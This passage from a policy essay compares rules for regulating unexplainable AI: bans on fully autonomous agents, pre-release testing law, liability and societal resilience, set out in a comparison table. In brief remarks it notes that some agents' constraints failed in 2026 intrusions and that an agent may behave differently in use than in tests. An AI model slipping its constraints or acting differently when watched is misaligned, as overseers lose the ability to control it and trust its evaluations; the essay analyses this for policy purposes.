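*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) would rule out only the highest level of agent autonomy, which it defines as systems able to write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". At lower levels, developers control what code an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent could create security breaches that no developer foresaw. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and recommends semi-autonomous systems that people can override. *AI Must not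 be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

This argument does not depend on inexplicability, since it would apply to a perfectly understood agent that nobody could stop but not to an inexplicable program that only reads scans. The claim about benefits has become less convincing, because many programmers now use agents that write and run code. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on whether its constraints hold, and in the intrusions of 2026 some did not. A bar on fully autonomous agents would therefore need a test for constraints. Mitchell and colleagues recognize this and call for new ways to verify that agents stay within them.

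Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so he would presumably oppose the injunction the four nonprofits want. His company would have to follow these rules, but could afford to comply more easily than a new competitor could. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

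None of these measures requires a developer to explain its model. This is consistent with Amodei's earlier admission, since a law requiring explanations now would prohibit his company's products. The waiting period could still give researchers time to examine a model before it is used to develop its successor.

Ramakrishnan reaches a similar position from tort law. Because lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for risks, he calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and sees an urgent need for regulation before release.

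In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on what happens outside AI developers' organizations. They expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defense. In the version of Hinton's case where every operation fails in the same week, resilience would mean having enough human surgeons to take over. Resilience helps whether or not anybody can explain the failure, but it does less for irreversible harms, so it can only supplement rules on release.

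### Comparing the possible rules

A legislature acting on these arguments could choose among four rules. It could bar systems that cannot be explained from every use that could substantially affect someone's life, as the Lords committee proposed. It could bar them only from particular decisions, such as criminal sentencing. It could allow any use once the developer had shown that the system was safe enough for it. Or it could let developers release any system and hold them liable for any harm it caused.

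| Rule | Hinton's AI surgeon | The triage assistant | An agent with broad access to other companies' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bar | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Bar by use | Depends on whether surgery is on the list | Depends on whether triage is on the list | Hard to classify, because it has many uses |
| Burden on the developer | Legal if the results hold up at different hospitals | Legal if it passes realistic tests, perhaps with the rule for chest pain | Probably illegal until better evidence exists |
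| Liability alone | Legal | Legal | Legal |

A complete ban on systems that cannot be explained is the hardest option to defend. It would prohibit a system even if it cured more patients than any alternative, and would remove many existing programs that help doctors read scans. Its main advantage is that a company could not evade it with misleading test results. But officials would have to decide what counts as an explanation, and companies would have a strong incentive to offer plausible explanations, whether or not they were true.

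Banning unexplainable systems from particular uses makes more sense where a proper decision requires giving reasons. A defendant should be able to challenge the grounds for his sentence, and Rudin's work suggests that an interpretable model would be nearly as accurate for sentencing as an unexplainable one. Such a ban works less well for general-purpose models, since the same chatbot can write a poem and advise on a prison term. The legislature would have to regulate whoever used the chatbot for the prohibited purpose, as the EU's AI Act does with some of its banned practices.

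Relying on liability alone would let patients use the AI surgeon without waiting for a regulator. This is tolerable when accidents are small enough for the company to pay for and victims can prove what happened. It fails for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, and it gives the triage company a reason not to run its 1,000 replays.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer best fits the evidence on Hinton's surgeon. It lets good results count in a system's favor and requires the developer, who has the most access to the system, to produce them. The burden should rise with the possible harm and with the reasons to distrust the tests. But patients may die while a useful system awaits approval, and small companies may be unable to pay for the trials. A regulator would also need staff who could recognize a weak test, and many such people work for the companies it would be judging.

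This rule would still prohibit some systems in practice. If nobody can tell whether an agent behaves in use as it does in tests, its developer cannot meet the burden, and the agent stays off the market. The developer could meet it with a reliable explanation of how the agent chooses its actions, or with a record of good behavior in limited use, behind barriers that outside experts had tried and failed to break.
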